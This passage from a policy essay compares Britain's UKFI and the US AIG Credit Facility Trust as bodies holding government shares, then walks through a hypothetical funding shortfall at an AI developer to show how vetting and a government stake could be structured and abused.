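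Such a report does not show how officials use the shares or what companies do with the money. Roytburg recalls that TARP's inspector general told Congress in 2009 that taxpayers were not learning what recipients did with TARP money. When the government holds shares in an AI developer, it should also have to publish its votes and any requests it makes to the company. Officials could still evade this rule with an unrecorded phone call, but a company that wanted to resist could point to it.

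### Two bodies that held shares for governments

Britain and the United States both tried to put an intermediary between politicians and government-owned shares. Britain created a company, UK Financial Investments (UKFI), to manage its bank stakes. The United States used the AIG Credit Facility Trust, whose terms appear in the New York Fed's *AIG Credit Facility Trust Agreement* (2009).

| | UKFI | AIG trust |
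|---|---|---|
| Main holdings | Shares in RBS and Lloyds | Stock with 77.9% of AIG's votes |
| Lifetime | 2008 to 2018 | January 2009 to January 2011 |
| Mandate | Manage the shares commercially and at arm's length, with aims for financial stability and competition | Vote the shares in the US Treasury's best interests and maximise their value |
| Who appointed its heads | The British Treasury, its only shareholder | The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, after consulting the US Treasury |
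| Who could close it | The British Treasury | The Federal Reserve Board |

UKFI's chairman, Robin Budenberg, told Parliament in November 2013 that it never took instructions from the government. But Britain's most senior Treasury official had said that UKFI's people were "willing to take the odd instruction". The Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2013) covers five occasions on which political wishes and UKFI's work met:

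- **Bonuses.** The finance minister, George Osborne, wanted lower bonuses than Budenberg thought the banks could sustain. Budenberg said that Osborne accepted his arguments.
- **Lending by Lloyds.** The bonus of Lloyds' chief executive took account of lending to small firms, which Osborne cared about. Budenberg thought this suited the bank too.
- **Citizens.** Osborne doubted that British public money should support RBS's American bank. UKFI persuaded him to wait for a better time to sell it.
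- **Northern Rock.** When UKFI sold this smaller bank, it asked bidders to provide for the bank's charitable foundation. It ignored that money when it compared their bids.
- **The head of RBS.** UKFI advised the bank to change its chief executive, Stephen Hester, before privatisation. Budenberg agreed that this sped up his departure and said UKFI had also spoken to ministers. The East Anglian Daily Times reported that Osborne denied forcing Hester out.

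Budenberg had good reason to present UKFI as independent, and his account is hard to check because he argued that UKFI was more persuasive in private. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards had already concluded in *Changing banking for good* (2013) that the government interfered in both banks, sometimes directly and sometimes through UKFI. The Commission warned that people would increasingly see UKFI as a "fig leaf" and recommended closing it, because it doubted that making UKFI more independent would stop the interference.

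The government kept UKFI, praising its expertise. Budenberg's best argument was that staff with their own mandate can stand up to a minister in a way the minister's civil servants cannot. The delayed sale of Citizens supports this argument, if his account is right. UKFI later became part of another government agency.

The AIG trustees had stronger protection on paper. They had "absolute discretion and control" over the shares, subject to the agreement's terms, and could not work for the Treasury, the New York Fed or AIG. They could not elect anyone to AIG's board who had been a senior official at the Treasury or the New York Fed within the past year. They nominated 11 of the 13 directors AIG had in mid-2010.

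But the agreement set in advance how the trustees would vote on several changes to AIG's charter. The trustees needed the New York Fed's approval to sell any shares, and the New York Fed could remove a trustee it reasonably judged untrustworthy or negligent. All three original trustees had held positions in the Federal Reserve system, one for 36 years. According to the New York Fed, the Treasury recommended a replacement trustee in 2010.

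Political pressure on the trust came mainly from Congress. In May 2009, amid anger over AIG's bonuses, a House committee questioned the trustees about their independence. The trustees did not attend AIG's board meetings, while Federal Reserve officials attended nearly all of them. In Starr's later lawsuit over AIG's shares, Judge Wheeler thought the trust was not independent, but a New York judge cited the trustees' discretion in finding that the New York Fed did not control AIG.

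The trust has fewer recorded cases of political pressure than UKFI, but it lasted only two years, while UKFI lasted almost ten. Officials also had less need to influence the trust, because the Federal Reserve already had power over AIG as its lender. Neither body could stop officials from going straight to the company, and a government could pressure an AI developer in the same way.

### An AI developer that is short of $5 billion

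Suppose a developer needs $12 billion within nine months and will be worth $40 billion once it has the money. Passive investors offer $7 billion. A fund offers the other $5 billion for 12.5% of the company, a stake above the 10% threshold for vetting. On the last day before its deadline, the vetting office rejects the fund for hiding the names of its backers.

The table shows how the rules might then work. The amounts are invented.

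| Step | Who decides | Still missing afterwards | How a determined government could override it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Refuse the fund and give written reasons | Vetting office, with an appeal to a court | $5 billion | Order the office to refuse suitable investors |
| 2. Sell $2.5 billion of voting shares to investors with advance approval | The developer's board and the investors | $2.5 billion | Withdraw the approvals |
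| 3. Sell $1 billion of non-voting shares to passive investors at a discount | The developer's board and the investors | $1.5 billion | Scare buyers with talk of new taxes or export limits |
| 4. Postpone $0.5 billion of spending on computing | The developer's board | $1 billion | Demand that the work go ahead |
| 5. Decide whether the shortfall would seriously harm the country, and whether a loan or contract could prevent it | A minister, under tests set by law | $1 billion | Apply the tests loosely |
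| 6. Buy $1 billion of non-voting preferred stock on terms published in advance | An independent holding body, if the developer agrees | None | Replace the body's heads |
| 7. Sell the stock in eight quarterly instalments, starting within three years | The holding body | None | Change the law to delay the sale |

The government ends up with about 2.5% of the company and no voting rights. If a minister had instead bought $5 billion of common stock straight after the refusal, the government would have 12.5% of the company, with voting rights. The developer could also refuse the money at step 6 and cut another $1 billion of spending.

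Vetting, the first step, is the most dangerous because a government that wants shares can create the capital shortage itself by refusing good investors. Separating the vetting office from the body that holds the government's shares helps, as does a right of appeal. But an appeal may achieve little if officials cite national security, as they do in CFIUS cases. A legislature could reduce the temptation by requiring its own approval for any government stake that follows a refusal.

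Officials could also skip the private steps and press the board to sell to the government at once, as they pressed Intel's board. Vetting investors early also protects a developer from this pressure, because a company with nine months of cash can resist longer than one with nine days.

The final sale is easier to protect. The contract could let the developer buy back, at the market price, any stock that the holding body fails to sell on time. A government with a majority in the legislature could cancel that right, as Congress changed the banks' repayment terms in February 2009. But it would have to do so openly and might owe the developer compensation.
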